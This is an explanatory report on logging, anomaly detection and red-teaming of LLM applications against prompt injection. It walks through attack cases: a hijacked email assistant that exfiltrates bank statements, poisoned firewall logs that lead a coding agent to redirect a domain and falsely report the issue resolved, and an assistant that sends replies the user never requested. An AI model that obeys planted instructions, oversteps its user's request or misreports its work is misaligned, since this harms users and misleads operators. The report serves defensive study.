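# Logging, anomaly detection and red-teaming of LLM applications in production

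## Prompt injection and the three controls

Logging, anomaly detection and red-teaming are three security controls that companies apply to products built on large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Logging records what the product does. Anomaly detection flags behaviour that is abnormal or unexpected for it. Red-teaming means attacking the product, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

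Logging, anomaly detection and red-teaming are old practices in computer security. They have a new use with LLMs because text that a model reads can change what the model does, and nobody has found a way to rule that out. Security researchers have used the term "prompt injection" for exploiting this weakness since 2022.

### How an LLM application is put together

An LLM application consists of a model and the software around it. The developer writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions in ordinary language about the job and how to do it. The user enters a request. The software fetches relevant material, such as documents, web pages or database rows, and adds it to the model's input. Many applications also have tools, which are outside functions for tasks like sending email or running code. A tool call is one request by the model to such a function, with its arguments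 and the returned result.

An agent is an application that chooses and carries out actions through tools. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the agent's loop in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Software sends the model the text so far, and the model outputs the name of a function and its inputs. The software then runs the function and adds the result to the text for the next round.

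A language model processes the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page as one continuous sequence of tokens (words and word fragments). Developers tag each part with its role and train models to prioritise the system prompt over the user, and to treat tool results as information rather than instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these tags determine which role the model perceives. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained small classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. When they ran the classifiers on injected text, the classifiers assigned it to the role it imitated, whatever its tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

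In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types something into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine never interprets the user's input as an instruction. This fix can't be applied to an LLM, which only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. OpenAI takes the same view of its own products. Shortly after it launched a browser with a built-in agent, Fortune (2025) quoted the company as calling a full solution unlikely.

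### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the injected text into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in something the model will read later, such as an email, a shared document or a product review, and doesn't need to use the application. NIST distinguishes the two by whether the attacker has access to the model's input box or controls an outside resource.

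Direct injection is also usually aimed at the company that runs the application, while indirect injection often harms a user who only asked for help. Logs of a direct attack therefore lead to an account that the company can suspend, but when the attack is indirect they lead to the victim's account, and an investigator has to work back to the content that carried the instructions.

Specialists disagree about how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, defines it as an attack on an application that combines trusted instructions with untrusted text, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model itself, for instance to obtain an answer that the model would normally refuse. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* instead classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application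 Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose risk lists many security teams use.) When an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy did the same, Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called it a misclassification. The 2025 edition puts both under a wider heading, direct prompting attacks.

Willison's distinction is the more useful one for interpreting test results. How often a model complies with harmful requests is weak evidence of whether an application built on it will leak a customer's files, because that depends just as much on the application's tools and permissions.

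### An email assistant

Suppose an assistant can read a user's mail, search the user's files and send messages. The user asks it to deal with the overnight mail, which includes a message from a stranger who has planted instructions in it.

When the assistant calls its mail tool, text from a stranger's email enters the same stream as the user's request. If the injection works, the model's next tool call is a file search that the user never wanted. The results enter the stream, and the model then calls the sending tool to email the files' contents to a stranger's address. After that it may process the rest of the inbox and give the user a summary as usual. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes nearly the same case, with bank statements as the stolen data. NIST describes a worse variant, in which the planted text makes the assistant email copies of that text to everyone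 in the user's contact list.

The assistant used its own tools, with permissions the user had granted, and the attack involved no stolen password or malicious software. Each call looks ordinary on its own, but the combination is dangerous. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, which summarises an OWASP report, practitioners rely heavily on a rule of thumb from Willison called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. One injected message can turn any agent with all three into a channel for stealing data. The email assistant has all three and needs them to do its job well.

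The planted text can also be a statement of fact rather than an order. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The claim of approval is an attack only if it is false, and the assistant often cannot check.

They also measured how well models stay within what a user has asked for. In one experiment, the user asked only for a summary of some emails, but the assistant also had a tool for sending replies. An assistant built on Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B sent a reply anyway in 54.0% of cases when the email claimed that somebody had authorised one, and in 49.8% of cases when it didn't. So most of the unwanted sending did not depend on a false claim of authority. Anyone looking for attacks in such an assistant's logs will have to distinguish them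 from many cases where the assistant simply overstepped, and will need the user's request as well as the email to tell that anything went wrong.

### Prevention and what it leaves over

Developers have several ways to make the email attack less likely to work or less harmful if it does. They train models to give less weight to instructions in outside content, and they put filters in front of the model to catch malicious text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, which uses plausible pretexts to deceive people, and that filters usually miss the fully developed ones. Catching such an attack amounts to detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

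Limits on what the assistant can do are more reliable because they hold even when a prompt injection succeeds. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker whose employer caps refunds in software because it expects customers to deceive the worker occasionally. David C recommends the stricter rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, the email assistant would lose the file search and the sending tool whenever a stranger's message was open. This is safe but removes much of what the user wanted the assistant for.

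Human approval is the usual compromise. Meta's "Rule of Two", also in the OWASP report, lets an agent act on its own with two of Willison's three properties but requires a person in the loop if it has all three. OpenAI's agent asks for confirmation before completing a purchase, and the company tells users to check carefully what they are confirming. The protection depends on how carefully users check, and someone who delegates their email presumably wants to avoid reading it.

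Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can close the gap entirely. An attacker can always supply a context in which the forbidden action would be proper, and a defender who rejects all such contexts will also reject genuine ones. They present this as an informal argument, not a theorem. It assumes that the agent cannot verify the claim, but some claims can be checked. For example, an assistant could look up the approval in the expenses system. Still, the argument fits the direction of official and industry advice. When OWASP (2026) announced its new list of top risks, board member Steve Wilson urged companies to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to put enforceable controls on what it can access and do.

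Logging, anomaly detection and red-teaming address the risks that remain after prevention. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance on AI agents. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the agencies want red-teaming throughout a system's life, continuous monitoring and logging of tool use, and human oversight of any action that is hard to reverse.

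### What each control does, and when

Logging runs continuously and helps people work out what happened after an attack, but it doesn't prevent one. In the email case, a good record would let an investigator trace the sent message back to the file search and then to the stranger's email, and look for the same email in other users' inboxes. NIST lists two ways a company can use this information, which are to act against a malicious user or to fix the weakness that the attack exploited.

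Anomaly detection works on the same records, or on the events as they happen, and its usefulness depends on its timing. If a detector flags the email session after the file search but before the message is sent, software can hold the message and nothing leaves. If it flags the session an hour later, the files have already leaked, though the company can still warn the user and block the next attempt. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide to attacks on deployed AI systems, estimates that automatic blocking can reduce the harm to zero when detection confidence is high enough. It also warns about false positives, since blocking a harmless session breaks the product for a legitimate user.

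Detection may also catch an attack before it succeeds. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their text over several tries, so a run of failed tool calls can be an early sign. OpenAI reports that it can update its monitors quickly when it learns of a new attack, without waiting to train the model further on safety.

Red-teaming starts before any attack has been recorded. Testers need a threat model, which states what the attacker can see and control and what counts as success. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes one for an agent much like the email assistant. The user has mentioned something private, such as a passport number, in an earlier conversation that the attacker knows nothing about. The attacker writes one email, and the user asks the agent to summarize the latest email. The attack succeeds if the agent sends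 the private information to the attacker's address and fails if it only writes the summary.

NIST warns that an evaluation before release captures the system at one moment, and that new attacks, new data or a more capable model can change the result, so testing has to continue after launch. The controls also support one another. Teams can set the detector to look for weaknesses that testers find, and testers can repeat incidents recorded in the logs.

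### What the evidence has to settle

Logging, anomaly detection and red-teaming work only if the logs hold what an investigator needs, alerts point to real attacks, and testers find weaknesses before attackers do. This last condition is the hardest to verify and matters most, because a company that red-teams its product is relying on its own people to find its weaknesses first.

Reviews of logging designs can show that a design omits information an investigator would want, but not whether anyone has needed that information in practice. Incident investigations can show whether it was needed, but only one case at a time and only for attacks that someone noticed.

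The cleanest evidence on alerts comes from controlled tests. Researchers run a detector on sessions they have labelled in advance, so they can count both missed attacks and false alarms. But they also choose the mix of attacks and harmless sessions, which may look nothing like a company's real traffic. Practitioners' reports come from real traffic, but practitioners choose what to publish and can seldom know how many attacks they missed.

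Red-teaming figures come from attack competitions and automated attackers, and most are attack success rates (successful attacks divided by attempts). These rates don't show what criminals are doing, and they depend heavily on how hard the attackers tried. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested one email assistant, a fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, while an automated attacker that targeted the assistant's grasp of context and revised its attempts as it went succeeded 96.7% of the time. A company that had run only the fixed set would have missed this weakness. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the testers stopped early, though a high one does establish that a weakness exists.

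Public vulnerability databases, vendors' advisories and breach reports are the only sources that can show who reached a weakness first, but they are patchy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection as the top risk in OWASP's 2026 list, for the third time running, although it would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that security teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the low count could also mean that attackers have made little use of the technique. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen them adopt it significantly. Another possibility is that companies are suffering injections but lack the logs to recognise them.

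## What the logs of an LLM application record

A conventional web log is seldom enough to identify a past prompt injection. It records who connected, when and to which page, but a hijacked assistant may read, search and send within a single connection. Developers therefore also log each of the model's steps, and must choose where in the application to place this logging and how much text to keep.

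### How software builds a trace

Recording depends on instrumentation, extra code that writes a log entry whenever the application takes a certain kind of step. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026, describes the common forms. A developer can wrap the function that calls the model in a second function that records its input and output. Agent frameworks also have hooks, which are set points where the framework runs the developer's recording code.

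A span is the log entry for one operation, from start to finish. When one operation starts another, the new span stores the identifier of the first operation's span, called its parent. All spans from the same session share a trace identifier. Software can use these identifiers to rebuild the session as a tree, with the user's request at the root and the model calls and tool calls on branches below it.

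The tree shows which piece of software started which, but not which text led the model to act. In the email assistant, the same loop starts the mail tool and, a few seconds later, the file search. Both spans have the same parent, and nothing in the tree connects one to the other. An investigator who wants to know why the search happened has to read the model's input from just before it, which is where an injection would be. Wang and colleagues point out that this material is largely unstructured text, whereas identifiers and operation names have a fixed structure, so programs can sort and count them.

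### Recording inside the application or at its boundary

Wang and colleagues compare several logging designs, most of which record from inside the application, through wrappers, hooks or the agent framework itself. Code in that position has access to the user's request, the model's full input and the name of the active agent, but it covers only the steps that someone has instrumented.

Fewer designs record activity at the application's boundary, where calls leave it. The design by Mishra and colleagues sits in a gateway that all calls from agents to outside services must pass through. Agent-Sentry intercepts sensitive tool calls before they run. AgentSight monitors an agent's encrypted traffic with its model and the agent's effects on the machine from the operating system, without changes to the application.

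Boundary recording captures calls from code that nobody instrumented, and an attacker who controls the agent can't easily switch it off, but it lacks context. For the email assistant, most companies already have such a recorder in the mail server. Its log would show that a message left the user's account for an outside address at a certain time, but the entry would look the same if the user had written the message. To learn more, someone has to match that entry to a session in the application's own log. Wang and colleagues found only a few designs that combine both kinds of recording.

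### What OpenTelemetry stores by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names and formats for monitoring data, so that one company's tools can read records from another's. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define spans for calling a model, retrieving documents and executing a tool. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover agents. Both documents have the status "Development", so the field names may still change.

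The conventions give each field a requirement level. They require or recommend fields such as the model's name, the number of tokens and the name of the tool. Fields that hold content are opt-in, so a developer has to switch them on. These include the system prompt, the messages to and from the model, the arguments and results of tool calls, and the retrieved documents. Greptime (2026), a vendor of monitoring software, likewise says that one line of code starts the recording of calls to OpenAI's models, but that capturing prompts and answers takes an explicit setting.

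OpenTelemetry gives practical reasons for this default. Content is often large and sensitive, storing it is expensive, regulations may restrict it, and the staff who watch for slow responses shouldn't necessarily be able to read users' messages. For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, the project recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference to it in the span. The project has no standard format for those references yet, so each company has to devise its own. The conventions also allow software to truncate long messages, which saves space but could leave planted text near the end of a long email out of the log.

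### The hijacked email session as a log

The table below shows how the email attack might look in a log that records both content and permissions. The details are fictional. Each letter identifies a tool call and links the model's request to the entry for the tool that ran.

| Entry | Parent | Operation | Input or arguments | Output or result | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Session starts | User A: deal with the overnight mail | Summary for the user, after entry 7 | User A's login |
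| 2 | 1 | Model call | System prompt and user's request | Request for `read_mail` (call a) | – |
| 3 | 1 | Tool runs: `read_mail` (call a) | Inbox, since 18:00 | Full text of 12 messages; message 7 is from an outside sender | Read mail: standing grant from user A |
| 4 | 1 | Model call | As in entry 2, plus the 12 messages | Request for `search_files` (call b) | – |
| 5 | 1 | Tool runs: `search_files` (call b) | Search for bank statements | Full text of 3 files | Read files: standing grant from user A |
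| 6 | 1 | Model call | As in entry 4, plus the 3 files | Request for `send_mail` (call c) | – |
| 7 | 1 | Tool runs: `send_mail` (call c) | Outside address; text of the 3 files | Sent | Send mail: standing grant from user A; no confirmation |

An investigator would probably work backwards from the message that went out. The arguments in entry 7 give its recipient and the stolen text. The model's input in entry 6 contains the same text, which came from the file search. The model first called that search in entry 4, when the only new material in its input was the overnight mail. One of those twelve messages came from a stranger and contained instructions to find and send bank statements.

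Four questions matter most in such a case, and each depends on a particular field.

| Question | Where the answer is | OpenTelemetry field | Stored by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the instruction come from? | Result in entry 3 | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No |
| What did the agent do? | Tool names in entries 3, 5 and 7 | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Yes |
| Under whose permission? | Permission in entries 3, 5 and 7 | None | No |
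| What data left, and where did it go? | Arguments in entry 7 | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | No |

A company that kept the default settings could learn only the outline of what the agent did. Its log would show calls to a mail tool, a file search and a sending tool, in that order. A user's request to find an invoice and forward it to an accountant would produce the same sequence.

### What an investigator loses with each field

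Suppose the company stores everything except the results of tool calls and the model inputs that repeat them. The log still shows that the assistant read mail and then searched files, but not which message carried the instructions. The investigator can open the user's mailbox and read all twelve messages, unless someone has deleted the one with the instructions. Finding other victims is harder, because the logs of their sessions don't contain the text of the messages the assistant read.

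If the log omits the tool arguments, the investigator knows that a message went out but not its contents or recipient. The mail server's records may show the recipient, but a call to another outside service might leave no second record. The company would then have to assume that the attacker has every file the search returned.

Only the permission field shows whether user A confirmed this particular message, gave a general permission months ago, or had no part in it because the assistant was using a service account with wider access. The remedy is to improve the confirmation screen if the user clicked "approve", or to add one if the software never asked. OpenTelemetry defines eight fields for tool execution, but none of them records permission, so a company that wants this information has to add its own field.

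The user's request is easy to overlook because it looks harmless, but without it a hijacked session can look just like a task the user wanted done.

Once more than one person uses the assistant, log entries from the same session need a shared session or trace identifier. A busy application writes entries from many sessions at once, and without the identifier, the mail reading, the file search and the sending appear as three separate events among thousands. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, recording software should include the conversation identifier when it is readily available, but developers who manage the conversation history in their own code may have to add it themselves.

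Even the complete log shows only that message 7 was in the model's input when it requested the file search, not that the message caused the search. Engineers can test the link by rerunning the session from entry 4 without the message. Wang and colleagues describe a tool called DoVer that works this way on ordinary agent failures. It changes a suspected message, instruction or plan, reruns the rest of the task and checks whether the outcome changes. To do this for an attack, a company needs the exact input, including the system prompt, and the model version. It should also repeat the run several times, since a model can respond differently to the same input.

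### Permissions, reasoning and links between agents

Wang and colleagues looked for these kinds of information in 16 published logging designs, using ten yes-or-no criteria in three groups:

- **Where a design records:** over a whole run, at single calls to models or tools, or at messages between agents and other components.
- **What it records:** the context of the agent and its task, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions.
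- **How it records:** from inside the application or at its boundary.

They found that designs commonly keep inputs, outputs, measurements and context, while a smaller set keeps reasoning or permissions. They cite five designs that have begun to fill this gap, two by recording reasoning and three by recording permission-related information. They explain that software can copy an input or output directly at the moment of the call. Reasoning and permissions aren't visible there unless another part of the system exposes them and links them to the action. An investigator therefore often won't have the information in the permission column of the table above.

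A record of reasoning is a plan or rationale that the model wrote before it acted. In the email case, the request in message 7 might appear in the plan, which would save the investigator a good deal of reading. Such a record is weaker evidence than the tool calls, because a model that has accepted an attacker's pretext may well repeat it as its reason. If the application recorded no reasoning, a tool such as Watson can try to reconstruct it from the agent's inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues caution that the result is an inference, and so less direct evidence than anything the agent wrote.

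Records of the links between agents are also patchy. Suppose the email assistant hands the file search to a second agent that specialises in documents. If each agent has its own log and neither records the handover, the second log begins with what looks like a normal request from a trusted agent, and nothing connects that request to the stranger's email. Wang and colleagues found that designs record each agent's own activity well but record less consistently who passed what to whom. Some designs do keep this information. For instance, the gateway of Mishra and colleagues attaches a delegation identifier that follows a task across agents and outside services. Gaps in these records can also hide leaked data. The survey cites AgentLeak, a study in which private information could pass between agents without appearing in the final answer, so a log of final answers alone would miss it.

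The survey is limited as evidence about real companies because it covers research designs and excluded industrial documentation, along with papers that only introduce a tool without enough technical detail. Commercial products may store more or less than these designs do. The survey's criteria also cover only whether a design includes a kind of information, not whether anyone has successfully investigated an attack with it.

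### Private data, redaction and retention

A log detailed enough to be useful to an investigator is also worth stealing. In the email example, the text of the three bank statements appears in entry 5 as a search result, in entry 6 as model input and in entry 7 as the body of a message. The log therefore holds three copies of what the attacker wanted, along with twelve private emails. The documentation of llmshieldr, a package for the R language that checks LLM inputs and outputs, warns that its audit logs can contain sensitive prompts, retrieved text and answers, and that developers should treat them accordingly.

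Redaction reduces the danger by removing private details before storage. In an example record from llmshieldr, a marker replaces an email address in a prompt, and the record keeps the name of the rule that removed it. The same rule, applied to the arguments in entry 7, would delete the attacker's address. The application can instead replace each address with a code that is always the same for that address. An investigator can then find every session that sent mail to the same address, and only a few people need the key that turns codes back into addresses.

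Another of llmshieldr's example records marks a retrieved passage as a critical case of indirect injection but lists its source as "unknown". An alert like that may stop one session, but it doesn't identify which document to delete.

Retention involves a similar trade-off. A company can delete message content after a few weeks and keep the names, times and identifiers for longer. This limits the harm if someone steals the log, but if an attack is discovered after the content is deleted, investigators will have only the sequence of tool calls, which looks like ordinary work.

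### Tampering and missing entries

Investigators also need to know that the log is complete. Many monitoring systems save money by sampling, or keeping only a fraction of all traces. Sampling has little effect on an estimate of average response time, but a company that keeps one trace in ten at random will usually have no record of an attack that happened once. When a developer sets up a separate store for content, OpenTelemetry's conventions recommend sending the content there whether or not the system keeps the span.

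Product faults can also cause missing entries. Microsoft fixed a defect in August 2025 that had left some file access by its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant out of customers' audit records, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* and Redmond's *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025).

In *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, Knowles (2026), a researcher at the monitoring company Datadog, tested the logging in Microsoft's tool for building agents. Knowles created a test agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's list of the events it should contain. Four kinds of administrative change were missing: changes to an agent's sign-in requirement, changes to its conversation logging, sharing it with other users, and publishing a new version.

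Because of these gaps, someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users, switched off the recording of conversations and published the result without any of it appearing in the audit log. Knowles found no sign that anyone had done so, but did not report searching customers' systems. Microsoft rated the problem "important" and had fixed all four gaps by October 2025. In later tests, changes to sign-in and to logging, the two most useful for concealment, again appeared in the log only some of the time. Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 that they could not reproduce this.

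Datadog sells software that monitors these logs, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But any customer can repeat its simple test by performing each action that should leave an entry and checking that the entry arrives. Companies can make tampering harder by copying entries straight to a separate system that neither the agent nor the people who edit the agent can change.

### Injection through the logs themselves

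A log that stores content also stores the attacker's text. This did little harm while only people read logs, but security teams now use language models to read them, sort alerts, summarise incidents and suggest remedies. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) describes this as a structural weakness because outsiders control many of the fields. For example, a website's log records the address each visitor requests and the name their browser reports, and the visitor can choose both. Detectors that use a model to read traces have the same weakness.

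Tenet Security, a startup that sells protection against misbehaving agents, demonstrated such an attack at the DEF CON hacking conference on 9 August 2026. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes the attack on a site behind the web firewall of Cloudflare, which carries about a fifth of internet traffic. The firewall blocked a malicious request and copied it word for word into its log. An analyst then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review the blocked event. The agent followed the instructions in the log entry, redirected the company's domain to an address under the attacker's control and reported the issue as resolved. Tenet says this worked in nine out of ten attempts.

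Tenet showed related attacks through two other monitoring services. In Datadog, a planted alert led Claude Code to run the attacker's code and reveal cloud passwords. In Sentry, which collects error reports from software, Sentry's own AI system accepted a false report and proposed the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. A second agent acted on that conclusion and ran the code. The problem of missing links between agents is acute here because the second agent's input came from a legitimate agent.

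The demonstration shows that the weakness exists, but it is weaker evidence of how common successful attacks would be. With only ten attempts, and assuming they were independent, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The attempts also involved only one agent in one configuration, which had permission to change the domain's settings. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens by stating that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That claim is based on market shares, 42% of those companies for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog, which don't show how many companies let an agent both read these logs and act on them. Tenet informed the three vendors in June, and neither article mentions a real victim.

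Tenet recommends blocking outbound network access by default, having a person approve every command, and reviewing each tool the agent can reach. An agent that reads logs often doesn't need the ability to act. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes Sieve, a tool with a restricted design. Its model reads sample lines to learn the log's format, then writes a small program that searches the full log. The program runs without outbound network access, so anything an injected instruction makes it collect can reach only the analyst's screen. The prompt also includes an instruction to treat the sample lines as examples, not commands, but this protection is weaker because models easily confuse the roles of different texts.

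For logs that contain untrusted material, the paper suggests further controls, including human review of the generated program and removal of suspicious text before the model reads it. In an investigation of prompt injection, however, removing that text removes the evidence. It is safer to let the model read everything and give it no tools that could do harm.

### Record-keeping law

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed legal duties, which apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify situations in which a system presents a risk, and support monitoring after it goes on sale and while it is in use.

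These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the Annex III uses, and gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendment took effect. Most systems already on the market by the relevant start date will be exempt until their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

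Once the rules apply, Article 19 of the EU AI Act will require providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, specifies otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system, as BAUER GROUP's compliance guide *Record-Keeping* notes. Article 12 sets a short list of items that must be logged, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance. The guide, however, presents this list as the minimum for every high-risk system.

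For everything else, the Act sets the purposes of logging but, as aai-institute notes in a guide for engineers, doesn't specify which data a company should record. A recruiter's agent that reads job applications would probably count as high-risk, and an applicant could plant instructions for it in a CV, as a stranger can in an email. Article 12 doesn't expressly state whether the agent's log must include the CV's text.

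*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls does not satisfy the article where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This is a proposed interpretation, and regulators have not yet applied the article to anyone. An ordinary email assistant probably falls outside the Act's high-risk categories, so the company that runs it decides what to record.

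## How well detectors find attacks in prompts and traces

A detector reads some of the data passing through an application, either live or from the log, scores how suspicious it looks, and raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. The main kinds differ in what they read and what they compare it with.

A text classifier is a small model trained on examples of attacks and of harmless text. In the email assistant, it would check the stranger's message for wording typical of an injection before the main model reads it. A model of normal behaviour compares the trace of each session with a profile of past sessions and flags any that differs, for example because the tools ran in an unusual order. An LLM monitor is a second language model that checks whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. To catch the email attack, it would have to detect that the user hadn't asked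 for bank statements to go to a stranger.

Developers usually test detectors on datasets where attacks are common, and many detectors score very well. Attacks are probably rare in a company's own traffic, so a detector with excellent test scores may still raise mostly false alarms there.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Recall is the share of attacked sessions that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. An analyst who works through the alerts cares more about precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks. Precision also depends on the attack rate. If π is the attack rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

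precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Here πR is the share of all sessions that contain an attack and raise an alert, and (1 − π)F is the share that are harmless but raise an alert.

Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 sessions, attackers hijack 20 of them, and the detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%. It flags 16 of the 20 hijacked sessions and 196 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 16 of the 212 alerts are real, a precision of about 7.5%. For half of the alerts to be real at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1.6%. If only one session in 1,000 were hijacked, the rate would have to fall to about 0.08%.

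Researchers often instead report F1, which combines precision P and recall R in one number, 2PR / (P + R), and is high only when both are high. F1 depends on the attack rate because precision does. The detector above has a precision and F1 of 0.8 on a test set that is half attacks, but its F1 falls to 0.14 in the traffic with 20 hijacks in 1,000 sessions.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect ranking. AUROC is good for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on the attack rate or on any threshold, but for the same reason it can't be used alone to predict how many alerts will be false.

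In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, one classifier had an F1 above 0.98 on data similar to its training data. Its precision fell from 0.893 when one sample in ten was an injection to 0.070 when one in a thousand was. Few companies know how common injections are in their own traffic, because they can count only the attacks they have detected.

### Text classifiers and the text that agents read

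Meta's PromptGuard 2 is a typical text classifier, small enough to check 512 tokens in under a tenth of a second. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) report in *LlamaFirewall* that the larger of its two versions caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate on Meta's own English test set. Meta designed PromptGuard 2's predecessor to flag any text that might divert an agent from its goal, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted. Meta therefore limited PromptGuard 2 to detecting explicit jailbreak techniques.

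A detector inside an agent mostly reads tool outputs, such as database records and confirmation messages. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen classifiers on this kind of text, using two public test suites, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Both simulate agents at work and give the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those sequences without a language model, so every output was certain to be harmless, then planted attacks in the data and ran the sequences again.

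The detectors' false-positive rates on harmless outputs ranged from 0% to 78.5% on AgentDojo and from 0% to 93.1% on τ-bench. One classifier, PIGuard, assigned a score of 1.00 to a plain confirmation of a password change. Another, ProtectAI v2, flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs. An agent needs several tool outputs to finish a task, and a single false alarm can stop it, so ProtectAI v2 would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks.

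Liu then set each classifier's threshold to give 1% false positives and counted the attacks it caught. PIGuard caught 95.1% on an older benchmark, BIPIA, but 2.1% on AgentDojo. Prismor caught 72.2% on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench. On the same two benchmarks, the larger PromptGuard 2 caught 69.4% and 57.9%, well below its score on Meta's own test. Horizon-Labs, the best of the fifteen, caught 82.2% on AgentDojo and 100% on τ-bench. At its default threshold, Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, but with a sample that small, its true false-positive rate could still be nearly 1%.

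Where developers have published their training data, it explains much of this pattern. PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 full inputs from BIPIA and 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, though it had those instructions only as short prompts. When they appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught them 52.1% of the time, compared with 55.8% for the nine instructions that were not in its training data. So training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was different. Horizon-Labs's training data contained none of the test attacks, but it did include structured documents and tool responses with planted instructions.

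*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers of malicious prompts on 18 datasets. The usual evaluation method, which mixes all the datasets and holds back a random part for testing, overstated AUROC on an entirely new dataset by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studied probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of the text. With standard training data, probes flagged a median of 80% of clean counterparts of attacked conversations and 98% of harmless look-alikes. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data cut these figures to 17% and 11% in familiar applications.

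Liu's environments are simulations, and the attacks were fixed in advance. An attacker who adapted to any of these detectors would lower its detection rate. The false-positive results don't depend on the attacker, and a company can repeat the false-positive test on its own tool outputs.

### TraceAegis and models of normal behaviour

A detector that models normal behaviour doesn't need examples of attacks. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds its profile from the traces of normal sessions, collected at a gateway between the agent and its tools. The method needs each tool's inputs and outputs and the order of the calls, but not the system prompt or the model's reasoning.

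The main example is an agent that directs clinic patients to the right department. It calls one tool to get a list of recognised symptoms and another to get recommended departments. It then calls each recommended department's own tool to fetch a checklist for the visit.

TraceAegis first gives every tool a level. Its algorithm starts from the earliest position at which the tool appears in any normal trace, then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all traces. For example, a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may fetch those two checklists in either order. The algorithm therefore puts both checklist tools on level three, below the symptom list on level one and the recommendation tool on level two.

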